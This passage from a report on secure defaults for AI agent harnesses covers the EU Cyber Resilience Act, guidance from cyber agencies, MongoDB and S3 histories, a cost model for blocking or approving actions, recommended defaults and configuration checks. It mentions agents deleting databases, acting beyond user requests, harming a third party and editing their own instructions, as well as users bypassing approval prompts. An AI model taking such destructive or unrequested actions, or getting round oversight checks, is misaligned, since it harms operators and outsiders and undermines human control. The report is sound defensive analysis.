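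The Act doesn't list the settings that a secure configuration must include. Manufacturers choose them based on their own risk assessment. The maker of a personal agent might argue, as OpenClaw's maintainers do, that a single trusted user doesn't need command prompts, and a regulator would have to decide whether that assessment was reasonable. For tailor-made products, the Act also lets the manufacturer and a business customer agree on a different configuration.

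cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* gives 10 December 2024 as the date the Act came into force, but most of its duties start later. Under the timetable in the 2024 text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the secure-default requirement applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from that requirement unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. It is therefore too early to look for any effect on agents.

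The Act can apply to free software, because its definition of a manufacturer, as reproduced by Springlex, includes someone who markets a product "free of charge". The main test is whether the software is supplied as part of a commercial activity. Codex is open source, but OpenAI earns money from the models behind it, so the Act probably covers Codex. It probably doesn't cover volunteers who publish an agent and earn nothing from it. An organisation that supports open-source software intended for commercial use can count as a "steward", with lighter duties that don't include the secure-default requirement.

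Hosted services can also fall outside the Act. The Act covers a manufacturer's remote processing, such as a server that a downloaded app depends on, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing. A service that people use only through a website is generally not a product under the Act, although other EU rules may apply to the company running it.

| Agent product | UK password ban | EU secure-default requirement, from December 2027 |
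|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker with a built-in agent | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code or Codex on a laptop | No | Probably |
| OpenClaw, downloaded free from its maintainers | No | Probably not, unless they make money from it |
| Paid software that a company builds on OpenClaw | No | Probably |
| Agent available only through a website | No | Probably not |

These are interpretations of the general rules, and no court or regulator appears to have decided any of these cases. If the interpretations are right, the Act may not cover the defaults that mattered most in the database deletions, because they were all settings of hosted services. Even in a product the Act covers, the requirement may not apply to a leftover goal, because it concerns cybersecurity, and a bad default like "Increase net worth" would be difficult to call a security flaw.

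### What official guidance recommends for agents

The most direct official advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Under "Secure by default", the agencies recommend that logging be on by default and that agents fail safe, stopping and passing the problem to a person in "uncertain scenarios". Elsewhere, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

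"Uncertain scenarios" is a weak trigger if the model has to notice its own uncertainty, as with OpenClaw's old instruction to ask "when in doubt". ASD's ACSC and its partners make a stronger recommendation in their section on human oversight. They want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and they want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as deleting critical records, before it happens.

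OpenClaw's no-prompt default is hard to reconcile with this. Claude Code's auto mode is less clear, because its classifier is separate from the agent and uses rules Anthropic wrote, but often no person sees the action before it runs.

The agencies also address some of the ways old values persist. They warn that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. They would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, which OpenClaw's configuration tool once allowed. And they recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts.

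That last recommendation comes closest to dealing with leftover goals. If xAI had compared the full prompt reaching Grok with an approved version, the retired instructions would have shown up as a difference. The comparison wouldn't help Scout's operator, who never approved a goal. Worse, an operator who saved the existing settings file as the approved version would be approving the garden-furniture goal.

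The agencies address the "Secure by default" section to both vendors and operators, whereas CISA's 2023 guidance puts most of the burden on manufacturers. An operator can configure an agent to fail safe, but that setting is then no longer a default. The section also gives no values for particular settings, so a vendor could follow it and still ship an agent with no spending limit.

Other bodies have published less on this subject:

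- ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December of that year. It has 13 principles and no provision on default settings. The nearest requirements are to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to consider the security risks whenever someone adds or changes a setting. ETSI also recommends, without requiring it, a log of changes to system prompts and configuration.
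- The US standards institute NIST plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only an outline for predictive AI, a different use case. "Super intelligence" is the term that US executive agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.
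- OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that works on software security, published a list of the ten most critical risks for agentic applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes its principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task needs. Auth0, which sells login software, interprets this to mean that autonomy should be earned and is "not a default setting". That is a good summary of how the principle would apply to defaults, but the wording is Auth0's.

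A fourth document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's policies or controls. This definition may not cover leftover goals. When an agent follows an instruction its operator forgot to delete, the operator never intended the action, but it's unclear whether the action counts as uninstructed.

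### MongoDB

The guidance on agents is too new to test, but two older products show what happens when a vendor tightens a default. The first is MongoDB, a database that many web applications use. By default, early versions accepted connections on all network interfaces and required no password, so anyone who found such a database on the internet could read or erase it.

In January 2017, attackers deleted the contents of large numbers of open databases and left notes demanding payment, often 0.2 bitcoin, then worth about $200. Many of the attackers had never copied the data, so victims who paid them got nothing back.

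It would be natural to assume that MongoDB fixed its default in response. In fact it had started almost three years earlier, as this timeline shows:

| Date | Change or count |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | With version 2.6, MongoDB's official Linux packages listen only on the local machine by default |
| July 2015 | About 30,000 open databases, counted by John Matherly, founder of the search engine Shodan |
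| December 2015 | About 35,000 open databases, by Matherly's count |
| January 2017 | About 28,000 databases held to ransom, counted by the researchers Victor Gevers and Niall Merrigan |
| Late 2017 | With version 3.6, every edition listens only locally by default |
| July 2020 | About 22,900 databases with a ransom note, as reported by ZDNet |
| Early 2026 | About 3,100 databases open without a password, counted by the security company Flare |

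The number of open databases therefore rose after the first change. Some were old installations that nobody had upgraded, but Matherly found that many were running version 3.0, which came out after the packages had switched to local listening. He suggested that people had upgraded the program but kept their old configuration files. As in Langflow, an explicit value in an old file would have overridden the new default.

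Operators also had a good reason to open new installations, because an application on another machine can't reach a database that listens only locally. Version 3.6 made opening them easy with an option called `--bind_ip_all`. MongoDB still didn't require a password by default, so an operator who changed only the network setting had an open database again. The official container image also listens on all interfaces, for the same reason as OpenClaw's, so its exposure depends on how the operator publishes its port.

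By 2026 the count was much lower, even though Flare found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers reachable from the internet. Accepting only local connections by default probably contributed, because someone who has to open a database deliberately has at least one chance to think about a password. Other causes are just as plausible. Attackers had spent years wiping open databases, the ransom notes got a lot of press, and many customers had moved to MongoDB's own hosted service, which requires a login. The counts also come from different people using different methods, and two of them cover only databases that attackers had already reached. It is therefore impossible to tell from the counts how much of the fall came from the default.

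### Amazon S3

S3 is Amazon's online file storage, which customers divide into containers called buckets. For years, companies leaked customer records by accidentally making buckets public. In November 2018 Amazon added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any rule that would open a bucket to everyone. It was on by default for buckets created through Amazon's website, but not for those created by programs.

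Amazon closed that gap in April 2023, after announcing the change the previous December, by turning the setting on for all new buckets, however customers create them. A script that used to create a bucket and then make it public now fails at the second step unless its owner adds a line that removes the block first.

Amazon didn't change existing buckets. A website might have been loading its images from a public bucket since 2015, and Amazon couldn't tell that bucket apart from one somebody had opened by accident. Blocking both would have broken the website. Owners of old buckets had to review them and turn on the block themselves.

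The monitoring company Datadog found that the share of its customers' buckets covered by a block rose from 73% to 79% between its 2023 and 2024 reports, and thought the new default was a likely reason. The share of buckets that were effectively public, so that anyone could read them, barely changed, going from 1.5% to 1.48%.

The change may still have worked. Most buckets were never going to be public, so extra protection on them has little visible effect, and some of the fifteen are public on purpose. Datadog's customers may also pay more attention to their settings than other people do. Going by these figures, though, a new default seems to work slowly when most of the exposed cases are old or deliberate.

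In January 2023 Amazon changed a default for existing buckets as well as new ones, when it began encrypting every new file added to them. Applications could keep reading and writing files as before because Amazon handles the encryption automatically. A vendor can change a default for everyone if nobody depends on the old behaviour, but people often depend on open access.

Agent vendors have an additional problem when operators run the software themselves. Amazon controls S3's servers, so a new default applies to every bucket created afterward. A new default in OpenClaw or Langflow reaches only operators who install the update, and few of the vulnerable servers in the year-long Ollama scan appeared to have been upgraded.

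### Do strict defaults make people turn protection off?

The main objection to secure by default is that strict settings annoy people, who then switch them off and end up less protected than they would have been with milder settings. CISA and its partners accept part of this, acknowledging that secure defaults can affect how customers operate software and that some customers have been unwilling or unable to adopt better standards.

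The best evidence for the objection among agents comes from Claude Code, where most users had loosened the old approval default. MongoDB's history also supports it, since many databases were open even though they ran a version whose packages listened only locally by default. But neither case shows that a permissive default would have been safer. If Claude Code had not asked for approval by default, the users who kept its prompts would probably have run without them.

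The objection is stronger when the alternative to a strict default is a moderate one. Suppose 100 people install an agent, and give each person an invented risk score of 1 under strict settings, 3 under moderate settings and 10 with all protection off. If everyone keeps the moderate default, the total risk is 300. If the default is strict and 60 people turn all protection off, the total is 40 × 1 + 60 × 10 = 640. That is lower than the 1,000 for no protection at all, but more than twice the total for the moderate default. With these scores, the strict default beats the moderate one only if fewer than about 22% of people turn all protection off.

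The outcome therefore depends on how many people disable the protection and how much of it they lose when they do. S3 interrupts someone once, when they try to make a bucket public, and the owner can lift the block for that bucket while keeping it on the others. Approval prompts recur, and the quickest way to stop them may be a mode that approves everything. Anthropic made a similar argument for auto mode, which it first offered as a safer alternative to bypassing permissions.

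The S3 figures are some evidence that people tolerate a strict default that rarely gets in their way. The share of protected buckets rose by six percentage points in a year, which probably wouldn't have happened if customers had routinely removed the block from new buckets. There appears to be no comparable before-and-after study of an agent, although the vendors could run one. OpenClaw loosened its command default in April 2026, and Anthropic changed Claude Code's in August. Comparing harmful actions among similar users before and after either change would provide much better evidence than the histories of a database and a file store.

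## Which defaults should fail closed, and which should not?

A default can be too permissive or too restrictive. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes one agent that sends an email when its user had only authorised a draft, and another that asks permission for a trivial, reversible action that the rules already allow. Failing closed prevents the first mistake, but a harness that failed closed on everything would constantly make the second, and its users would soon look for a way to turn the checks off.

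### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the loss if the agent carries out a harmful action, and C the cost of blocking a legitimate one. A harness that always allows the action loses p × H on average. One that always blocks it loses (1 − p) × C. Blocking is therefore better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p > C / (H + C).

In one invented case, an agent tries to delete a storage volume that holds a company's live data. Losing the data would cost $200,000, while blocking the deletion would cost $5, because somebody would have to delete the volume by hand. In a second invented case, the agent tries to read a project file. A harmful read might copy a password into a log and cost $50 to clean up, while blocking the read would waste $1 of somebody's time.

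| | Deleting the volume | Reading the file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, p | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Loss if harmful, H | $200,000 | $50 |
| Cost of a wrong block, C | $5 | $1 |
| Average loss if allowed | $200 | $0.05 |
| Average loss if blocked | About $5 | About $1 |
| Better default | Block | Allow |
| Break-even chance of harm | About 1 in 40,000 | About 1 in 51 |

The agent is equally reliable in both cases, so a developer who considered only the model's error rate would give both actions the same default.

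The harm from a wrong block depends partly on what the harness does next. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer method. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Even that rate would be a nuisance if each wrong block ended a long task, but most lead only to a retry.

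Anthropic's classifier also shows why one level of strictness doesn't suit every action. Its fast first stage flags actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted, compared with 17% for both stages together, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. If those rates applied to the invented cases, each volume deletion would cost about $14 with the first stage alone and about $34 with both. Each file read would cost about 9 cents with the first stage alone and about 1 cent with both.

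### When is it worth asking a person?

Let d be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, and R the cost of one review. If the reviewer never refuses a legitimate action, asking is better than allowing when

d × p × H > R

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch harmful requests and how long they take. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so the request looked harmless.

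People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, with a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. People who also saw the original instruction, the file's history and a sentence describing the combined effect approved 24.2%, with a median of 33.2 seconds, but they refused more of the legitimate requests (14.2% compared with 8.3%). Much of the improvement probably came from the extra information, because a plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be chance.

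At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, the ordinary review costs about 27 cents. The next table uses that figure for two volumes, one holding live data and the other holding test data that would cost $1,000 to rebuild. The 45% row matches the ordinary prompt in this study, and the 5% row matches Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts.

| Average cost per deletion | Live data, H = $200,000 | Test data, H = $1,000 |
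|---|---|---|
| Always allow | $200.00 | $1.00 |
| Always block | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 99% | $2.27 | $0.28 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 45% | $110.27 | $0.82 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 5% | $190.27 | $1.22 |

For live data, the harness should ask a reviewer to approve deletions only if the reviewer catches more than about 97.6% of harmful ones. Otherwise, it should block the deletion. For test data, asking is best if the reviewer catches more than about 27%. Below that, the drawbacks of asking outweigh the benefits, and the harness should allow the deletion. If a reviewer is tired and likely to miss more harmful deletions, the harness should therefore be stricter about live data and more relaxed about test data.

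No study of approval prompts has found anything close to 97.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes did things they hadn't asked for. Those asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. They let through 35% of the requests to permanently delete an old work timesheet and 21% of the requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. They also approved 88% of the unrequested calls to an airport to confirm a flight, but many people might welcome such a call, so not every approval was a mistake.

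Each prompt can also make the next one less effective. In Turan (2026), *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a simulated reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then gets steadily worse. When the harness sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and didn't measure it in people, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the decision to require a review should account for the attention it takes away from later ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known-bad requests into the queue to measure what reviewers catch, which would give an operator a measured value for d.

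### Where the rule breaks down

Developers rarely know p. Li and colleagues found unsafe action rates of 7% to 33% for agents with full instructions, but they designed the safety tasks to tempt the agents, so everyday rates should be much lower. It may be easier to start from the break-even chance, which was 1 in 40,000 for the volume of live data. To show with 95% confidence that harmful deletions are rarer than this, an operator would need a record of about 120,000 deletions, none of them harmful. Few operators will have that, so most will have to choose the default based on the size of the possible loss.

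The chance of harm can also change without warning. An open gateway might receive only harmless requests for a month before an attacker finds it. The chance of harm is probably higher when a setting is missing, because an agent with no chosen goal is more likely to do something unwanted than one with a goal somebody wrote.

Unreviewed errors can also cause further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for this. In its worked example, the initial harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, so the simple rule would call for no reviews. When the further errors are included, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

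The rule leads to bad choices if the person applying it ignores harm to others. MJ Rathbun's operator had isolated the agent from their own data, so their own H was close to zero, while Scott Shambaugh bore the harm. Vendors have a similar problem because they hear from users who dislike prompts much more often than from strangers whom an agent has hurt. H should include everyone's losses, so defaults should be stricter for anything that reaches people outside the operator's control.

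Averages are also a poor guide to losses that can't be undone. A company might absorb a thousand losses of $200 but go out of business after one loss of $200,000, even though the totals are equal. For a loss like that, it makes more sense to make the action reversible than to estimate p more precisely.

### Options between stopping and proceeding

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into twelve kinds of failure and found every kind at both autonomy levels it compared. The failures differed between levels in their form, how far they reached and whether anyone could undo them. This suggests that developers should limit the damage an agent can do as well as decide how often it asks for approval.

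*CAGE-1* (2026) suggests that an agent lacking permission or evidence could refuse, but could also narrow the action, quarantine it, pass it to a person or mark its output as not in effect. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that a missing input should block the next step without ending the task. If a manager tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why, then continue.

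In tests with seven models, checks built into the harness blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorised tasks usable. Putting the same policy in the prompt was much less reliable. One older model, GPT-4o, completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks with no special instructions but only one after the prompt told it to be careful.

There are at least five useful options between refusing an action and carrying it out:

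- A draft. The agent writes an email or post and a person sends it. This costs a few seconds of the person's time.
- A dry run. The harness shows what a command would change before anything changes. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an automatic approver that saw a report of each command's effects blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 1.0% of safe ones. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. The text of a command can hide a lot. One task involved a script called `check-deps.py` that read a file of secrets and tried to send it out.
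- Read-only access. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude can read files and explore, but it normally can't edit the source until the user approves a plan. Sessions in which the user has made bypassPermissions available can be an exception, because in an interactive terminal Claude Code then only instructs the model not to edit.
- A sandbox without a network. The agent can work on files but can't send them anywhere. In auto mode, a sandboxed command has no network access by default. Claude has to name the hosts it needs, and an approval opens them for that command alone. The sandbox doesn't protect everything inside it, and Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can still delete the working folder.
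- Delayed deletion. Suppose the owner of the $200,000 volume notices 99 out of 100 harmful deletions in time and restores the data at a cost of $1,000. The average loss is then 0.001 × (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $200,000), or about $3. That is less than the $5 cost of blocking, and nobody has to answer a prompt.

### Recommended defaults

The table applies all this to twelve settings. "Evidence" means that an incident, a measurement or an experiment directly supports the recommendation. "Judgement" means that the recommendation follows from the rule and a rough guess about the downsides.

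| Setting | Recommended default | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty goal | Don't start, and ask for a goal | The harness can't guess what the operator wants | Some evidence, from tests with missing information |
| Placeholder credential | Reject it or replace it with a random one | Anyone can look it up | Judgement |
| Missing authentication | Refuse connections | Strangers could control the agent | Evidence, from open servers and a researcher's takeover |
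| Network address not chosen | Listen on loopback | Opening it later takes one setting | Some evidence, from MongoDB |
| Safety checker unavailable | Block what it would have reviewed | Otherwise a crash removes the protection | Judgement |
| Approval request unanswered | Refuse that action and continue other work | Silence isn't consent | Judgement |
| Deletion | Delay it, or block it if a delay is impossible | The loss can be large and permanent | Evidence, from three deleted databases |
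| Public posting | Save a draft | The harm falls on other people | Some evidence, from one incident and one experiment |
| Spending limit | Zero for purchases and a low cap on model fees | Costs can grow while nobody is watching | Judgement |
| Step limit | Pause at a safe point, save the work and report | A long run may be useful or stuck | Judgement |
| Tool version | Keep the approved version until somebody accepts a new one | An update can change what the tool does | Some evidence, from the registry census |
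| Agent edits its own instructions | Save the edit as a proposal | A bad edit affects every later session | Some evidence, from one incident and one software flaw |

The check for an empty goal belongs in the harness because models don't reliably stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it shouldn't. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Models were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only involved reading. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

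Newer models may do better, but in this study, skill at completing tasks didn't predict skill at stopping. *AgentCanary* (2026) also tests harmless but vague requests that become dangerous if the agent guesses. A harness can check for a blank field with one line of code, without relying on the model.

A missing value can also make a single command dangerous. `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything in the folder named by the variable `DIR`, but if `DIR` is empty, it targets everything at the top of the disk. Anthropic recommends writing `"${DIR:?}"/*` instead, which stops with an error if `DIR` is empty. Google's "default-token" example used `:-`, which substitutes a value, and would have failed closed with `:?`.

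A missing credential doesn't have to stop the program, because software can create a good one. OpenClaw's setup generates a token by default, even for a gateway that only listens on loopback. A random token suits every operator but no goal does, so it makes sense to generate the token automatically and leave the goal empty.

When a checker is unavailable, the system should block only the actions that checker was meant to review. If Anthropic's servers are reviewing a session's actions and return no verdict on one, Claude Code refuses that action. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built has separate verdicts for "violation" and "unknown". In its cautious setting it blocks both, but the operator can still tell a dangerous action from a gap in the evidence. In a test with one agent, this monitor cut the share of runs with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

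Claude Code also offers a good model for unanswered requests. If Claude tries to delete something like the user's home folder in auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the session continues. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking.

The right step limit is harder to judge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. That is common practice, but it doesn't show that ten is a good limit. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do more harm than letting it finish, so the agent should pause only between operations.

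Kraishan found that MCP servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity warning from the scanner, though this doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses. Pinning a tool to one version keeps any security flaws that version already has, so the harness should tell the operator about updates and make them easy to accept. An operator who never reads the notices could still end up with a tool that is years out of date.

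Claude Code protects its own settings folders, and an ordinary permission rule can't approve edits to them in advance. But the protection doesn't cover the notes in Claude's memory folder, and bypassPermissions turns it off. Asking the operator to approve every note would produce a lot of prompts. For notes that contain instructions, a reasonable compromise would be a list of proposed changes that the operator can read at the end of the day.

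### The case for permissive defaults

An agent that refuses everything is useless. In ClawsBench, an agent that does nothing on a safety task scores zero, a result Li and colleagues describe as "safe but unhelpful". Most of what agents do is harmless, so most blocks are mistakes. On a single-user machine, the owner can already run any command, so an approval prompt only slows them down. Stopping can also cause harm if the agent's job is to keep something running.

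Strict defaults can also backfire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompts didn't show what a command would do.

These are good reasons to let agents read and edit project files freely, especially when version control can restore the old text. They also support letting agents run local commands without approval prompts on a machine with one user and nothing valuable on it. They are less convincing for the twelve settings in the table.

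An agent isn't useful without a goal, so requiring the operator to set one adds almost no work. A generated token takes no effort. Configuring authentication and the network address takes some work during setup, but it doesn't interrupt the agent every day. The single-user argument supports defaulting to loopback, since a person who uses the agent on one machine never needs to open it to others.

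That argument doesn't apply to public posts, because they affect people who never agreed to the owner's choices. Some agents need to post without waiting, for example to answer customers. Their operators can allow posting in one channel and keep the draft default everywhere else. Deleting data through a cloud service also affects more than the owner's machine, and the data may belong to customers. Tool updates bring in code that somebody else wrote, so the owner's right to run anything on the machine doesn't mean they have agreed to run the new version.

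When a safety checker breaks overnight or nobody answers an approval request, the best argument for letting the agent go ahead is that stopping would interrupt the service. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a system for controlling robots, handles this well. It rejects ordinary actions when a check fails but can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or calling for help. An operator could likewise authorise an agent to renew one certificate or send one alarm without waiting for approval. This wouldn't cover an emergency that nobody had predicted, so it may be worth having a person on call for some services.

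Deletion can also be urgent. If a disk fills up at night, a delayed deletion doesn't free space, so the operator would need to choose in advance which temporary folders the agent may empty immediately.

The same approach works for limits. An agent that legitimately spends money or runs for days needs a higher cap, which its operator can set before it starts. A low default may interrupt useful work the first time, but the operator will find out why.

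The usefulness argument is strongest for an agent's power to edit its own instructions. An agent that remembers corrections saves its user from repeating them, but it can't do this if its proposed edits go unread. Operators who value this could reasonably let the agent save facts and preferences without approval, but still require approval for changes to its goal, permissions or rules about acting in public.

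Another proposal is to let users write their own rules instead of fixing defaults. Yan tested a version of this by asking 35 people to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. They blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who had to review every action. The study recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully random. If most people choose "ask", the developer still has to decide what happens when nobody replies.

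## How can a team find leftover defaults before and after release?

Even if a vendor adopts every default in that table, some customers will still run old values from a copied file, so the people who run an agent need to check which values it uses. The seven checks below are listed in the order a team should do them. A team can do the first four on a developer's laptop, but the last three require the agent to be running in production or in a close copy of the production environment.

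Scout, the invented market-research agent, can serve as the example again. This is its settings file:

```yaml
goal: "Email ten garden-furniture shops and ask for prices"
token: ${SCOUT_TOKEN:-change-me}
listen: 127.0.0.1
allow: ["python *"]
price_tool: "npx -y @example/price-search"
```

### 1. Print the effective configuration

The team starts by having Scout print every value in force and where it came from:

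| Setting | Value in force | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Email ten garden-furniture shops and ask for prices" | Settings file |
| Token | "change-me" | Fallback in the settings file, because `SCOUT_TOKEN` is missing |
| Listening address | 127.0.0.1 | Settings file |
| Spending limit | −1 (unlimited) | Scout's code |
| Commands that need no approval | Any Python program | Settings file |
| Price tool | Whatever version the package manager picks | Package manager |

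Nobody could have found the spending limit by reading the file, because it isn't there. A real program should hide its tokens in this output but can still print the origin, and the word "fallback" is enough to reveal the problem.

Codex has a command for this, `/debug-config`. According to *Codex CLI Live Configuration* (2026), it lists the configuration files in order of precedence, the state of each feature and the source of any company policy. Bolin explains in *tui*, a note on a change to Codex's code, that the command used to show only the names of settings that don't come from a file, such as those a company sends to its employees' machines. Users couldn't look up the values on disk, so Bolin added them to the output.

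Claude Code's `/status` command gives less detail. Anthropic says it lists the settings files the program loaded but not which file supplied each value. Tracing a value to its source by hand is difficult because environment variables don't have a fixed place in the order of precedence. `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` overrides the model named in any settings file, while `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` applies only if no file names one.

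This check finds hidden fallbacks and unexpected overrides. It can't show whether anyone chose the garden-furniture goal, because copied and deliberate goals both come from the settings file.

### 2. Make the important fields required

Scout shouldn't start without a goal, a token and a spending limit. Its developers could add this function:

```python
def required(settings, name):
    value = settings.get(name)
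    if value is None or str(value).strip() == "":
        raise SystemExit(f"Set {name} before starting Scout")
    return value
```

The function rejects missing and blank values but accepts a spending limit of 0, which the earlier line with `or` turned into no limit. It has to run before Scout fills in its defaults, or it will accept the default spending limit of −1.

The error message should show the operator where to look. Since a May 2026 test release, OpenClaw's error message for a missing API key has included the place the program checked, such as an environment variable or a line in the configuration (OpenClaw, 2026). Without this information, an operator who set the key in the wrong place might conclude that the program is broken and paste the key directly into the code.

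A required field catches only missing values. "change-me" passes, and so does the "TODO" that somebody types to get past the error.

### 3. Refuse to start on known placeholders

In April 2026, OpenClaw (2026) removed the sample credential from its example settings file and blocked the gateway from starting if an operator had copied the old one (change 64586, in version 2026.4.12). The gateway checks the credential in use, so it catches the placeholder whether it came from a file, an environment variable or the command line. According to a comment in the code (OpenClaw, 2026), emptying the example file doesn't protect people who follow an older guide.

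The code removes any spaces around the credential, then compares it with a fixed list. That April, the list contained one token, "change-me-to-a-long-random-token", and one password. It didn't include three other sample tokens from OpenClaw's security guide ("replace-with-long-random-token", "your-long-random-token" and "your-token") or "my-gateway-token" from E2B's quick start. OpenClaw may have added them since, but it would be risky for operators to assume so.

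Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, has a version of this check that its developers ported from OpenClaw. Their tests show several differences:

- Hermes rejects more placeholders, including "changeme", "your_api_key", "placeholder" and "***".
- If the token for a chat service is a placeholder, Hermes logs an error and turns off that service, while the rest of the program can keep running.
- A blank chat token produces only a warning, and the service stays on.
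- If Hermes's own server listens on all interfaces, it also refuses keys shorter than 16 characters. The minimum was 8 until June 2026.
- If the server listens on loopback, Hermes allows a placeholder key.

The length rule catches short keys that nobody thought to list, but it misses "my-gateway-token", which is exactly 16 characters long. The loopback exception is reasonable on a laptop, but if the operator later puts a reverse proxy on the same machine, strangers can reach the server through the proxy. The check won't apply, because the server is still listening on loopback.

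Developers could keep a list like this complete by running an automatic test that checks that the program rejects every sample credential in their documentation. Such a test would have found the tokens in OpenClaw's guide that were missing from the list, but not samples in other people's tutorials.

### Why a sample goal is harder to detect

Scout can safely reject "change-me" because no operator should use it as a token. The sample goal is harder to screen out, because a garden-furniture company might really want Scout to email ten shops and ask for prices. Its wording doesn't show whether an operator chose it or left it in by accident.

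If the goal matches a sample that Scout's developers have published, Scout should ask the operator to confirm it instead of refusing to start. But as with RustyClaw's persona file, a small edit, such as changing "shops" to "stores", is enough to avoid an exact match. A looser comparison would catch that edit but also flag more goals that people chose deliberately. Asking a model whether a goal looks like a sample would probably work for "Solve world hunger", but it would be less useful for a plausible goal such as asking for prices.

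Neither method catches a goal that was right when it was written but is now out of date. To catch these, a team can require two more fields, a named owner and a review date, which are much easier to check than prose. Scout can look up the owner in the company directory and refuse to start a new run if that person has left or the review date has passed. If the sample file contains `goal_owner: your-name`, the program can reject that value just as it rejects a sample password.

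People can defeat this by copying a colleague's name or moving the date forward without reading the goal. Even then, it gives the team someone to ask. MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't explain some lines in SOUL.md and would have needed such a person.

### 4. Scan the repository

Scout's file has two problems that a scanner can find. The price tool has no version number, and `python *` lets the agent run any Python program without approval. Kapner and colleagues found problems of this kind in about 15% of the setups they scanned. They recommend that teams choose a version for each tool and narrow each permission to the commands a task needs. They also note that setting a tool's version doesn't set the versions of the packages it depends on. Setting those requires a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package.

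A scanner can also be wrong about what a permission does. Kapner and colleagues' scanner flagged permission to run `find` because its `-exec` option launches other programs, but according to Claude Code's documentation, commands that use `-exec` or `-delete` still need approval. A second program, written to check the scanner, downloaded the flagged repositories again and confirmed 8,435 of 8,549 findings, but it applied the same rules and so could not catch this mistake. Correcting the rule removed 36 findings in settings files and 26 in skills, and the number of setups with a warning fell from 503 to 488, before the researchers reviewed individual cases.

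The second program could catch coding mistakes in the scanner but not this error, because the same team wrote both programs with the same wrong idea of how Claude Code behaves. A warning can therefore be wrong even when two scanners agree on it.

A better test uses the product itself. The team can give Claude Code blanket permission for `find` in an empty project, have it run a harmless command with `-exec`, and see whether it asks for approval. The test should also include `-ok`, the option that the developers of the GitHub bug-fixing assistant overlooked. Kapner and colleagues recommend keeping such test cases for each version of a product, because the rules change. Before version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, for example, a project's own settings file could turn on bypassPermissions. The same line in that file is still dangerous in an old installation but has no effect in a new one.

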